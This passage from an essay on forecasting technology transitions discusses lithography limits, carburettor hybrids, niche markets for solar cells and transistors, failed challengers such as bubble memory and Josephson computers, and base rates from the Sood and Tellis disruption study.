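| Less depth of focus, larger lenses | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 nm |
| *k*₁ achieved in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 384 nm |
| *k*₁ achieved in research | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 nm |

That is a sixfold gain, and none of it came from the wavelength, the term that the experts had treated as decisive. When Henderson was writing, experts had moved the limit to about 200 nanometres, which optical tools would reach in three or four years at the industry's rate of progress. But the 248-nanometre tools described in the previous section had passed that limit by 2001.

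Challengers to optical lithography had to print ever smaller features to compete. Engineers designed the first X-ray tools to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres, but by 1994 an X-ray tool had to print features of around 100 nanometres to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by then. The industry site SemiWiki attributes X-ray lithography's failure mostly to the false assumption that optical tools would never print features smaller than 250 nanometres.

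Fabian Pease, who reviewed the failures of electron-beam and X-ray lithography, concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than the established one. That is too strict as a general rule, since chipmakers repeatedly moved to shorter wavelengths of light for far smaller gains. It is more useful to write out the formula behind a claimed limit on the established technology and ask who could change each term. In lithography, lens makers, resist suppliers and customers could all change terms in the formula.

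### Where the carburettor's late gains came from

A carburettor uses the flow of air into an engine to draw in fuel. Electronic fuel injection, which replaced it in cars during the 1980s, sprays in a measured amount. The carburettor improved unusually fast near the end of its use in cars, and the management researcher Daniel Snow has studied it as an example of such a "last gasp".

Snow's explanation, as the strategy scholar Rita McGrath summarizes it, has two parts. One is that buyers for whom the old technology works badly leave first, which raises its average performance because the remaining uses suit it better. The other is that the old technology borrows from the new one.

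The average performance of an old technology can rise without any improvement in the technology itself, if the products that perform worst are the first to switch to the new one. Suppose that half of all carburettor cars are small ones that travel 40 miles on a gallon of petrol, and half are large ones that travel 20. If makers of large cars switch to fuel injection over five years, the average for carburettor cars rises from 30 to 40, or 6 percent a year, although no carburettor has changed. Following one class of car, or holding the mix of classes fixed, avoids this error.

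CBS News' *When Does Your Product Need to Die?* cites Snow's finding that makers extended the carburettor's life with technology borrowed from fuel injection. *Revisiting the feedback carburetor* (2024), a hobbyist's account, says the result was usually an improved version of the previous year's model, with electrical control of the fuel mixture. These carburettors worked well when new but became maddening to repair as their control systems aged.

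*Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, Snow and Nathan Furr's later study of carburettor makers between 1979 and 1992, found that such responses improved products and delayed the switch to fuel injection for a time. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, Snow and Furr put the delay at about 25 percent, or one year. About 18 percent of car models kept carburettors for that extra year, which was valuable to the manufacturers but would barely matter to a ten-year forecast.

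Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, argue that a late burst of improvement in the old technology can give an incumbent false hope, but can also fend off the new technology. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the improvement came from changing customers, and whether the parts borrowed from the new technology leave room for further gains.

### What hybrids do

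An electrically controlled carburettor is a *hybrid*, a product that combines parts of the incumbent and the challenger. Hybrids can give a challenger time to mature, prolong the life of an incumbent, or become a lasting design, and a single hybrid can do more than one of these.

Early ocean steamships also carried sails, which gave steam engines time to improve. The *Savannah* took more than 29 days to cross the Atlantic in 1819, and its crew ran the engine for about 80 hours, or 11 percent of the time, and sailed the rest. Sails saved coal and could bring a ship home if its engine or only propeller failed. They became less useful as engines needed less coal and liners gained a second propeller. Cunard's last liners with auxiliary sails were the *Umbria* and *Etruria*, both launched in 1884.

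The carburettor hybrids prolonged the carburettor's use, but they also prepared their makers for fuel injection. In *Intergenerational Hybrids*, Furr and Snow (2015) found that firms that developed hybrids improved their current products and later made better fuel-injection systems. These firms were also more likely to survive than those that only refined the carburettor. However, the firms chose their own strategies, so the more capable ones may simply have been more willing to build hybrids.

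MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hybrid Trap* takes the opposite view, that mature companies build watered-down hybrids because they will not commit to the new technology, which leaves them exposed to newcomers. Both views can be right, about different firms, but neither is enough to tell whether the new technology will win.

Intel's processors used a large, complex set of instructions, while rival chips used a smaller set of simple, fast ones. Intel's P6 design of 1995 still accepted the complex instructions, so existing software ran, but translated them internally into simpler ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Hybrid Technologies* counts the P6 as a hybrid that outlasted the disruption it responded to.

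Petrol-electric cars are harder to classify, because plug-in hybrids were a short stage in Norway but are still growing in the European Union. Toyota released the Prius, the first mass-produced hybrid car, in 1997, and Tesla bet on fully electric cars in 2006, as the American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) recounts. According to ACEA, the European carmakers' association, hybrids without a plug rose from 12 percent of new cars in the European Union in 2020 to about 35 percent in 2025. Plug-in hybrids rose from 5 to 9 percent, and battery-electric cars from 5 to 17 percent. In Norway, where taxes strongly favoured battery-electric cars, plug-in hybrids fell from over a fifth of new cars in 2021 to under 3 percent in 2024, while battery-electric cars reached 89 percent.

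Furr notes in INSEAD Knowledge that many drivers of electric cars once owned a Prius. This is weak evidence that hybrids lead buyers to electric cars, because people drawn to one kind of low-emission car would probably have been drawn to the other anyway.

### Speech recognition, one component at a time

Neural networks came into use in speech recognition as part of a hybrid system. The standard system divided a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, and an *acoustic model* scored how well each slice matched each fragment of a speech sound. A *hidden Markov model* combined those scores with the probabilities of moving from one fragment to the next to score whole sequences. A pronunciation dictionary linked the sounds to words, and a language model gave likely sentences higher scores.

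Between about 2009 and 2012, researchers replaced the statistical formulas in the acoustic model, called Gaussian mixtures, with deep neural networks and kept the rest of the system. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports results from several laboratories. The figures are percentages of words wrong, except for Bing, where they are percentages of sentences with an error.

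| Task | Gaussian mixtures | Neural network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Bing voice search | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| Google voice input | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |

On telephone conversations, both systems had trained on 309 hours of speech. The Gaussian system needed about 2,000 hours to match the neural one.

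Replacing the whole pipeline took longer. In *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), Chan, Jaitly and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon trained one neural network to turn sound directly into letters. It got 14.1 percent of words wrong on voice searches, or 10.3 percent with help from a separate language model, against 8.0 percent for the best hybrid. Two years later, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues at Google reported error rates of 5.6 percent for an improved version and 6.7 percent for the conventional system. The test data changed between the two papers, so only the comparisons within each are reliable, but they are enough to date this crossover to between 2015 and 2017.

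The complete neural system had to beat the hybrid, which was already much better than the old Gaussian system. A forecaster who had measured the neural system's progress against the Gaussian system would have predicted the crossover too early. Once a good hybrid exists, it belongs on the chart as a third line, alongside the old and new technologies.

### Testing whether the new component is taking over

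A hybrid's appearance shows that someone has found a use for the new component and made it work with the old ones, but it gives little indication of what comes next. Researchers began building hybrids of neural networks and hidden Markov models for speech recognition around 1990, nearly twenty years before neural networks became the standard acoustic model. An early launch also doesn't show whether a hybrid will help or hinder the challenger. *Blocking and Bridging*, a study of both strategies, finds that early introduction is essential to each.

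The share of the work done by the new component is more informative than sales figures, which don't measure it. For a steamship, that is the share of the voyage under engine power, and for a plug-in hybrid, the share of distance driven on electricity from the grid. A hybrid without a plug gets all its energy from petrol, and ACEA's hybrid category includes *mild hybrids*, whose small motors mostly assist the engine. In 2024 the European Commission reported that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide on the road as in official tests, largely because drivers used electricity less than the tests assumed.

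If the work has no natural unit, an analyst can remove or downgrade one component at a time and record how much performance falls. Counting components can mislead. For instance, some language models mix attention layers, which relate each word to the others, with layers that need less computation, and a few attention layers may do work that the rest cannot. Repeating the test on successive products shows whether the old component is becoming unnecessary. In speech recognition, omitting the separate dictionary and language model raised the error rate in 2015 but no longer did by the end of 2017.

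The ratio of the new component's share of the work to the remaining share can be used to project the trend. If the new component's share was 10 percent six years ago, 20 percent three years ago and 36 percent today, the ratio has grown from 0.11 to 0.25 to 0.56, a factor of 2.25 every three years. At that rate, the share would reach 56 percent in another three years. If the ratio has stopped rising over several product generations while the hybrid still sells well, the hybrid is more likely to last.

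## Who supports a technology while it is still worse

A new technology can earn money while it is still worse if it is sold in a hybrid, where the older technology does the hardest work. If it is sold on its own, it needs customers who will pay for something that most buyers would be right to refuse. Minicomputer makers were such customers for the 8-inch disk drive. Sometimes patrons add to what customers pay, as when neural networks survived on research grants and a small market for cheque-reading systems.

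### How sensible buyers can shut out a better technology

In *Demand, innovation, and the dynamics of market structure*, Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2007) simulate a market in which a technology's potential is not enough to ensure that investors fund it until it is ready. Customers want performance and a low price. Six firms start with an old technology, and 20 new firms later try one that is cruder at first but can eventually beat it on both counts. Each new firm relies on a loan until its sales can pay for research.

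The new technology failed to take off when customers bought the best product on sale, and also when they favoured the best-selling products. Customers were acting reasonably, since anyone who bought the new technology early would have to put up with a worse product, while everybody would share the later benefit.

The outcome changed when the modellers added *experimental users*, who buy a new technology because it is new. When these users made up 10 percent of demand, the newcomers survived long enough to push the leading firm into adopting the new technology, and that firm then drove them out. At 20 percent, the newcomers held a lasting position. At 30 percent, they took the lead in a third to two-fifths of cases.

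A separate market had a similar effect when the modellers added customers who wanted something cheaper than the old technology could provide. New firms that started in the main market still failed, but those that started in the cheaper market improved until they could enter the main one too.

The modellers assumed that the new technology had higher limits, so their simulation can show how a superior technology might fail from neglect, but not how often neglected technologies are superior. They checked their results by varying a dozen other parameters, but only by 10 percent in either direction. Experimental users do exist, though. Malerba and colleagues mention the sportsmen who bought early cars, and a group of eye surgeons who persisted with artificial lenses for cataract patients while many of their peers thought other treatments were better.

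### A new use, with its own demands and money

Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, explains such markets by comparing them to speciation, the formation of new species. Biologists think a new species often forms when a small population becomes isolated and adapts to different conditions. Levinthal argues that the critical event in technology is similar and occurs when someone puts an existing technology to a new use, though the technology itself may hardly change at first.

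When a technology moves into a new market, users there judge it by different criteria, which changes the direction in which it develops. They may also have more money to spend on it, which changes how fast it develops. After several generations, the product can improve enough to return and compete in the market it came from. Adner and Levinthal, in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies*, apply this idea to wireless communication and the internet, neither of which they trace to an isolated technical breakthrough. On this view, a forecaster who watches only for laboratory breakthroughs can miss the more important move into a new market.

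Levinthal assumes that a suitable use already exists. The researchers who developed *strategic niche management* thought that cleaner transport and energy technologies often lacked one, since a new technology may not fit existing infrastructure, regulations or habits. Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, in *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998), therefore proposed that governments and other sponsors deliberately create a niche and later dismantle it.

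The sponsors first *shield* the technology from ordinary competition, for example with a subsidy. They then *nurture* it through trials with real users, in which they try to improve the product, learn what people want from it and recruit supporters. Finally, they expose it to the market in stages. *Interrogating protective space* calls this last step *empowering* and includes in it efforts to change what the market rewards. If the technology overtakes its rival after such a change, the new measure of performance may be as much the reason as any improvement in the product.

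The approach has a modest record. In *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, Schot and Geels (2008) reviewed ten years of case studies and found that many trials concentrated on the technology, treated users' preferences as fixed and had little connection with one another. They quote Hoogma and others, who had earlier admitted being "over-optimistic" about the method. By then, researchers had used it to explain past projects but had not yet run one by its rules. In an earlier survey, *Niches in evolutionary theories of technical change* (2007), Schot and Geels say that such deliberately created niches often never get beyond pilot projects.

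### Solar cells, from satellites to rooftops

Solar cells had both kinds of niche. The first was space, where there is no grid and batteries are heavy and run down. The American satellite Vanguard 1, launched in 1958, had a battery-powered transmitter that stopped within months and a solar-powered one that ran until 1964. Bistline, in a review of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, puts the cost of solar electricity in 1957 at $300,000 per megawatt-hour, or $300 to run a one-kilowatt heater for an hour. The energy-policy researcher Gregory Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, reports that the American space programme and Defense Department made up more than half of the world market in the 1960s and 1970s. That market was tiny, well under a megawatt a year until the mid-1970s.

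By then, solar cells for use on the ground cost about $20 a watt, against roughly $100 for those on satellites. Telephone companies bought them for repeater stations, which relay signals across empty country, and some people bought them for homes far from a power line. These buyers compared the cost of solar power with that of delivering fuel or batteries, so the price of grid electricity didn't matter to them. World production reached about 20 megawatts in 1983, at around $12 a watt.

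Calculators and watches need so little power that the price per watt hardly matters. Even at $20 a watt, a solar cell that supplies a hundredth of a watt costs 20 cents, and the owner never has to change a battery. The Japanese firm Sharp was a leader in these products and in solar-powered lighthouses and buoys, according to calv.info's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, a reader's notes on Nemet's later book. Nemet thinks these unsubsidized uses were important because they let the industry grow between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, when energy prices had fallen and governments had lost interest.

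Homeowners with a grid connection already had cheap electricity. In the 1990s some bought solar panels out of concern for the environment, but a mass market needed subsidies. Japan paid part of the cost of rooftop systems and cut the payment to zero over ten years. In the United States, a complete system cost over $10 a watt in 1998 and $6.20 in 2010. According to calv.info, Germany's renewable energy law brought in about €200 billion of investment for 30 gigawatts of capacity between 2004 and 2012, or nearly €7 a watt. Those 30 gigawatts were 1,500 times the capacity the whole world produced in 1983.

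*How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) describes solar power moving through a series of niches, each larger than the last and with buyers willing to pay less. This worked partly because solar cells are useful at any size, and the largest installations are a billion times bigger than the smallest. Nuclear reactors have no comparable small use, such as powering pocket calculators.

Although the niches kept solar manufacturers in business, Nemet's own analysis shows that much of the improvement came from elsewhere. He attributes nearly all of the fall in the cost of solar modules to factories that grew a hundredfold, a doubling of efficiency and cheaper silicon. Sales clearly paid for the larger factories. But universities and government laboratories achieved 10 of the 16 advances in record cell efficiency since 1980, and solar firms used surplus silicon from chipmakers and wire saws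 from the tyre industry.

### Transistors in hearing aids and weapons

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier, at the end of 1947. The first commercial product to use one was a Sonotone hearing aid, which the Computer History Museum dates to December 1952. It combined one transistor with two of the older vacuum tubes. All-transistor models followed in 1953, and by 1954 they made up 97 percent of hearing aids, according to the museum's *1952*.

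Early transistors were expensive, but the vacuum tubes in hearing aids drained expensive batteries, and the saving on batteries justified the price, according to Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*. By late 1952, Raytheon was making thousands of transistors a week for hearing aids. Many were too weak or noisy for that use, so the company sold them to hobbyists under another name. Radio & Television News (1956) put total transistor sales at probably under a million in 1953, over a million in 1954 and over three million in 1955. At three per hearing aid, a million transistors would supply about 330,000 aids, so a small consumer market could take a large part of early production.

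Malerba and colleagues give more credit to the American Defense Department, which wanted transistors for new weapons. They say that firms selling almost entirely to the military improved transistors enough to compete in civilian products, where transistors had nearly eliminated vacuum tubes by the mid-1970s. Military buyers probably influenced the later technology more than hearing-aid makers did. Hearing aids could use germanium transistors, which work badly when hot, but missiles and aircraft created a demand for silicon ones, and silicon became the industry's standard material.

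### Three tests for a niche

A niche is useful to a challenger if its buyers value something the challenger already does better. Solar cells, for example, immediately gave satellite operators a lighter, longer-lasting power supply. Buyers who are paying for a promise of future performance, or mainly for novelty, may leave before the product improves. One test is whether they would still buy today's product at full price if they knew it would never get better.

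The niche must also be large enough to pay for improvement. In the earlier experience-curve example, the challenger cost $300 after a million units, against $100 for the incumbent. A niche that buys 100,000 units a year would take ten years to double cumulative production and another twenty to double it again, and the challenger would still cost $192. Adner and Zemsky (2005), in *Disruptive technologies and the emergence of competition*, find that the threat to an incumbent depends partly on the relative sizes of the niche and the main market.

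Several niche markets can together support a technology when one is too small, provided that sales in each bring the cost down close to what the next group will pay. In the hypothetical example below, the markets buy one after another and manufacturers sell at cost.

| Market | Highest price buyers accept | Units bought | Challenger's cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300 | 3 million | $192 |
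| Second | $200 | 12 million | $123 |
| Third | $120 | 30 million | $87 |

The only gap is the $3 between the second and third markets, and a subsidy of less than $2 million would close it. Without the second market, bringing the cost down from $192 to $120 would take a subsidy of about $330 million. Without any niche, someone would have to provide the whole $1.1 billion calculated earlier. A forecaster should therefore list the likely markets by price and size and look for the widest gap between them.

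The last test is whether progress in the niche also improves the technology on the measure mainstream buyers care about. Calculators mostly used amorphous silicon, a thin film that works well in indoor light, whereas crystalline silicon came to dominate rooftops. Much of what engineers learned about calculator cells was of little use on a roof, though the revenue and manufacturing experience may still have helped the firms. The simplest check is to track the mainstream measure across successive niche products. If hearing-aid transistors get smaller every year but no better at handling heat, that progress is not bringing them closer to use in missiles.

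### When protection lasts too long

Protection can also keep alive a technology that its sponsors should drop. In the late 1930s the Dutch electronics firm Philips began work on the Stirling engine, which runs on heat from outside its cylinders and can use almost any fuel. The firm wanted a small generator for radios in places without mains electricity. When the generator was ready in the early 1950s, it was too expensive, and transistor radios would soon need far less power. Philips made about 150 of them and went on developing Stirling engines for other uses until the late 1970s. None was a commercial success, although Philips did well with a refrigerating machine that runs the same cycle in reverse. Arie Rip, one of the founders of strategic niche management, used the same programme to illustrate why new technologies need protection.

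Critics of the approach, including Anique Hommels and Wiebe Bijker, argue that innovations do better if they face risk and opposition from the start. Schot and Geels reply that the approach always included controlled exposure, and that without some protection many innovations would never start, because neither customers nor firms are asking for them. They agree that researchers should study how to withdraw support in stages, and they warn that too much support creates "white elephants". This is a reasonable defence of temporary protection, but it gives a sponsor little help in judging, while a technology is still worse, whether it will succeed like the solar cell or fail like the Stirling engine.

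A subsidy that falls on a fixed schedule helps more. Suppose the government expects the $300 challenger to get 20 percent cheaper with each doubling, and sets the subsidy to cover the expected gap with the $100 incumbent. After two doublings the subsidy is down to $92 a unit. If the cost has actually fallen by only 10 percent per doubling, the product still costs $243, and buyers must pay $151 when the incumbent costs $100. Most will stop buying, and the government will have spent no more than $390 million. If it had promised to cover the actual gap until it closed, it would have paid about $24 billion.

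Nemet praises Japan's declining subsidy for its predictability. Firms build large factories only if they can predict sales, so he considers a clear long-term schedule more effective than generous support that can suddenly disappear, as California's did in the 1980s. Generous subsidies can also raise prices. Solar prices rose in the mid-2000s while cumulative capacity grew from 2 to about 10 gigawatts, and Nemet attributes roughly half of the price increase to material costs and most of the rest to subsidized buyers' willingness to pay more.

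A strict schedule may still end support too soon. *Interrogating protective space* examined five areas in which supporters had sheltered solar power in the Netherlands, and reported that solar had so far failed to come into wide use. By the early 2020s the country had more solar capacity per person than almost any other. But most of the panels came from China, and the Dutch could have bought them without protecting a solar industry of their own. Dutch support probably did more to improve installation than to lower the cost of panels, since, as Nemet points out, firms learn installation locally.

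## How often challengers fail to overtake, and why

Histories of technology favour challengers that won, so they can greatly exaggerate the success rate. Suppose 20 of every 100 challengers overtake the incumbent, and historians write about 16 of those winners but only 8 of the 80 losers. A reader of all 24 histories would put the success rate at two-thirds, more than three times the true figure. Analysts can avoid this by choosing a market first and then counting every technology that entered it.

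### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) covers electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. Sood and Tellis chose markets of different ages that had at least two technologies and overlapped with earlier research. They included every technology they found that firms had ever sold in these markets, 36 in all, and followed them for about 50 years on average. They counted technologies as separate only if they rested on different scientific principles, so all magnetic disks are one technology and the sample includes none of the moves to smaller drives that Christensen studied.

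The study compared the best product of each technology on one main performance measure per market, such as light per watt for lamps. A new technology makes a *lower attack* if it performs worse than the leading technology when it first goes on sale, and an *upper attack* if it performs better.

They also distinguished *technology disruption*, a crossover on the main measure, from *firm disruption*, which happens when a firm that sells the new technology gains a larger market share than the biggest firm selling the old one. If the biggest firm adopts the new technology and stays in the lead, one technology can replace another without firm disruption. Where both happened, firm disruption followed technology disruption by about ten years.

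The counts below follow from the percentages that Sood and Tellis report.

| | Started behind | Started ahead | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 17 | 19 | 36 |
| Crossover | 6 (35%) | 14 (74%) | 20 (56%) |
| Firm disruption | 5 (29%) | 3 (16%) | 8 (22%) |

For a challenger that starts out worse, the relevant success rate is 6 out of 17. The overall rate of 56 percent is too high because most of the crossovers came from technologies that started ahead. The 16 percent that Sood and Tellis emphasize is too low because they divide the 6 crossovers from behind by all 36 technologies, including the 19 that started ahead.

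Crossovers were often not decisive. In four cases, two in computer memory and two in lighting, a technology that had lost the lead in performance later regained it. No such reversals were found in market share. Sixteen technologies never produced a crossover, and many that lost the performance lead stayed on sale. Dot-matrix printers survived alongside laser and ink-jet printers, and incandescent lamps outsold more efficient lamps for decades. Some customers also use both technologies at once, and the American Marketing Association's summary of a later study that Tellis co-wrote advises established firms to court them.

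### Why starting behind appeared to lower the risk

The study's most quoted result, stated in the abstract of the 2011 journal version, *Demystifying Disruption*, is that lower attacks reduce the *hazard* of disruption, the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The 2010 version estimated this effect only for firm disruption. Sood and Tellis left the direction of attack out of their model of crossovers because including it would have been circular. The 2010 estimate therefore does not show whether technologies that start behind are less likely to catch up, though a reader could easily take the abstract to mean that they are.

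Even for firms, the evidence is thin. The estimated coefficient is −2.60 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that starting behind cut the yearly chance of firm disruption by about 93 percent. The raw counts show the opposite pattern, with 5 of the 17 technologies that started behind disrupting the leading firm, compared with 3 of the 19 that started ahead. The model adjusts for price, order of entry, recent improvement, and the size and history of the firm that introduced the technology. Such adjustments can legitimately reverse a raw comparison, but eight cases of firm disruption are very few for a model with this many variables. When Sood and Tellis added interactions between the variables, the model failed to produce an estimate, which they thought was probably due to the small number of events.

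The result is therefore weak evidence about which firms will lose their lead, and no evidence about whether a technology will catch up.

### Five challengers that fell short

**Bubble memory** stored data as tiny magnetized bubbles in a thin film. It had no moving parts and kept its contents without power, so it looked like a sturdier replacement for disk drives. By the mid-1970s nearly every major electronics firm was interested, and the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I* gives an estimate of $1 billion for the research. On an Apple computer, one bubble-memory card carried out disk commands three to five times as fast as a floppy drive, according to ChipsEtc's *Texas Instruments bubble memory module (1977)*. But its price per bit never fell below that of floppy drives, and hard disks were getting cheaper too. Hard-disk costs fell 44 percent a year in Farmer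 and Lafond's data, so a rival would have to become about 330 times cheaper in ten years to keep pace.

Texas Instruments, National Semiconductor and Rockwell left the bubble memory business in 1981. Three years later, an article in an Intel handbook, *Diskless Computers Emerge with Proper Mix of Firmware, Processor, and Bubble Memory*, still predicted that bubble memory would replace floppy disks in portable computers. It ended up in military aircraft and satellites, and the Computer History Museum's *4 Mbit bubble memory array* also lists video games and machine-tool controllers. The makers' main selling point was robustness, and that claim seems to have been true. The museum's note on an Intel Bubble Memory advertisement says that bubble memories were probably more robust than hard disks.

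**Josephson-junction computers** were to use switches made of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when very cold. In the 1960s, IBM's Juri Matisoo built one that switched in less than a billionth of a second. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) describes how IBM expanded this work into a programme of about 125 people, with the National Security Agency paying about a quarter of the cost. In 1975 Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist known as a sceptic, called the technology the most likely route to a much larger and faster computer.

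In 1980 IBM rightly asked a committee how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. Twelve of the 15 members of a later task force voted to cancel the Josephson programme, but a new director won it two more years. A second comparison in 1983 was worse for Josephson chips, and IBM ended the programme. A Japanese government programme ended in 1989 with the same conclusion.

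*Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) reports that by 1983 IBM expected its superconducting computer to be only about three times as fast as silicon machines at launch, and that this lead would probably shrink. If silicon improved by 20 percent a year, as the speed of Intel's processors did between 1979 and 1994, it would close a threefold gap in six years. IBM's engineers had also failed to design a reliable fast memory chip, partly because the unit of magnetism that stores each bit has a fixed size. IBM's production line did make the thin insulating layers precisely enough, which critics had predicted nobody could do.

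Electrons travel about five times as fast in **gallium arsenide** as in silicon, according to The Scientist's *Gallium Arsenide*, so engineers hoped to build much faster logic chips from it. *New Super‐fast Semi‐conductor Material for Future Electronic Systems* (1984) said that it could well replace silicon chips in aircraft communications and radar. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray planned his Cray-3 entirely around it. In 1989, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silicon’s Speedier Cousins* reported that deliveries would begin in mid-1991, but Cray never sold one, according to an enthusiast's page, *cray 3 supercomputer*.

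More cautious forecasters did better. The textbook *Microwave Field-Effect Transistors* credited gallium arsenide logic with a fivefold speed advantage over silicon but predicted that heavy American investment in silicon would narrow the gap. A review for UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, suggested that most systems would combine the two materials. Gallium arsenide did become established in microwave circuits and lasers. It was at a disadvantage in logic because its wafers were smaller and more expensive than silicon's, and it had no equivalent of silicon's oxide, a stable insulating layer that Physics Today (1997) calls silicon's unique advantage.

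**The Wankel engine** replaces pistons with a three-cornered rotor that turns inside a roughly oval chamber. It is small, light and smooth for its power. The German carmaker NSU sold the first car with one in 1964, and in 1970 General Motors agreed to pay $50 million for the right to build its own. But the engine burned more fuel than a piston engine, and the seals at the rotor's corners wore out. Engineers improved the seals, but the design requires a long, thin combustion chamber, which loses heat and leaves fuel unburned because its surface is large for its volume. Oil prices jumped in 1973, while American emission rules were tightening, and General Motors gave up without selling a rotary car. Mazda used the engine in sports cars until 2012 and revived it in 2023 as a generator in a plug-in hybrid.

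**3D XPoint** was a memory that Intel and Micron announced in 2015. Like the flash memory in solid-state drives, it kept its contents without power, and the companies said it was up to 1,000 times faster. They hoped to sell it as a layer between flash and DRAM, the faster and more expensive memory that computers use while running. Finished drives responded only roughly ten times as fast as good flash drives, because the rest of the drive and the computer added delays. They cost far more than flash drives, and the 3D XPoint memory modules worked only with certain Intel processors. Micron left the business in 2021 for lack of demand. Intel began closing its 3D XPoint business in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

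### Which causes were visible beforehand

Most of these challengers had more than one problem. The table gives the clearest example of each cause.

| Cause | Example | What a forecaster could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent improved as fast | Silicon against Josephson chips and gallium arsenide | Silicon's past rate of improvement, but not how long it would last |
| A third technology took the opening | Semiconductor memory in uses where bubble memory might have replaced disks | That semiconductor memory was getting cheaper |
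| The niche was too small | 3D XPoint between flash and DRAM | The price gap, and roughly how many buyers needed something in between |
| A physical or cost limit appeared | The Wankel's combustion chamber, Josephson memory | The shape of the chamber from the start, the memory problem only after years of work |
| Users did not value the advantage | Bubble memory's robustness | What buyers already paid for sturdier storage |

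Third technologies are the hardest to foresee because the winner may not exist yet when the forecast is made, as in the case of X-ray lithography. Limits can also be hard to see. Keyes wrote in 1985 that they "must be discovered by expensive experience", and Mody reports that veterans of IBM's programme still disagree about which problem justified its cancellation.

The speed advantage was easier to check. Gallium arsenide's advocates quoted the speed of electrons, and Intel and Micron quoted the speed of the memory material, but customers would buy whole computers and drives. A forecaster could have asked how much of the advantage would remain in a finished product at launch, after the incumbent had improved for several more years. Asking this would have lowered expectations for three of the five.

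These five cases can't show how much each warning sign raises the risk of failure, since successful challengers often have the same signs. A high price is an example. In Sood and Tellis's sample, 15 of the 17 technologies that started behind were more expensive than the leading technology when they went on sale, but so were 17 of the 19 that started ahead. In their model, a lower price made disruption more likely, though only four technologies in the whole sample had one. In a summary for managers, also titled *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2014) conclude that price mattered less than quality.

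### Setting a starting probability

A *reference class* is a group of past cases that resemble the one in question, and its success rate can serve as a starting probability. The cases should share features that a forecaster could have known at the start. "Technologies with a promising niche and steady improvement" is a poor class if people recognize those qualities only after a technology has won.

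The 6 out of 17 from Sood and Tellis is the best available figure for a challenger that is already on sale, works on a different principle from the incumbent and trails on the main measure. It suggests a starting estimate of about a third. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 17 to 59 percent. That interval assumes the cases are independent, but technologies that compete in the same market are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

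Other figures that look relevant do not measure how often technologies that start out worse overtake. Seven of the ten lithography generations Adner and Kapoor studied took the market lead, but all ten started with better resolution than the leader. King and Baatartogtokh's 9 percent is the share of cases that fitted all of Christensen's theory, not the share of challengers that succeeded.

The figure of a third also needs several adjustments, which do not all point the same way.

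- **Technologies that never went on sale.** The sample leaves them out, so Josephson computers could not have counted as a failure. If a challenger is still in the laboratory and has an even chance of reaching the market, its starting probability is about 18 percent.
- **The deadline.** Sood and Tellis followed technologies for decades. If only a third of eventual crossovers come within ten years of the first sale, the chance of one in that time is about 12 percent for a challenger that has just gone on sale.
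- **Late successes.** Their lighting data end in 2000, when light-emitting diodes, on sale since 1971, still counted as a failure. These lamps have since become more efficient than the older kinds, which would raise the count to 7 out of 17.
- **Technologies with nothing to overtake.** The 17 include the incandescent lamp, which was the first technology in the lighting data. If the first technology in all seven markets was classified this way, only 10 of the 17 were real challengers, and six successes would be 60 percent.

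The next step is to update the starting probability with evidence about the particular challenger. Sood and Tellis tested their model by leaving out one technology at a time and using the others to predict whether it would cross over. Using only information from the time of entry, the model correctly identified 75 percent of the technologies that achieved a crossover and 63 percent of those that did not. It therefore predicted success about twice as often for technologies that crossed over as for those that did not (0.75 / 0.37). A prediction of success about doubles the odds, which raises a starting probability of 35 percent to about 52 percent. A prediction of failure lowers it to about 18 percent. Most single pieces of evidence, such as a few good years of improvement, should probably move a forecast no more than these predictions do.

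The chance that a particular challenger will win is also lower than the chance that something will overtake the incumbent. If three independent challengers each have a 20 percent chance, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An investor in one of them needs the 20 percent figure, and the incumbent's maker needs the 49 percent figure. The incumbent's record can help in estimating both. Keyes (2009), in *The Long-lived Transistor*, pointed out that nothing had displaced the transistor in half a century, despite newspaper stories in 1985 and 1990 about computers that would run on light. A long run of failed challengers is a reason to use a lower starting estimate against that incumbent than against an average one.

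A failure can also be temporary. In 1990 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer listed Josephson logic, bubble memory and the battery-powered car as technologies that had deserved a serious trial before companies discarded them, and added that such decisions might not last forever. Battery-powered cars have since returned to the market.

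## Neural networks before 2012

In 2012 a neural network won the annual ImageNet contest for programs that label photographs. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Within a year or two, computer vision researchers had largely switched to neural networks.

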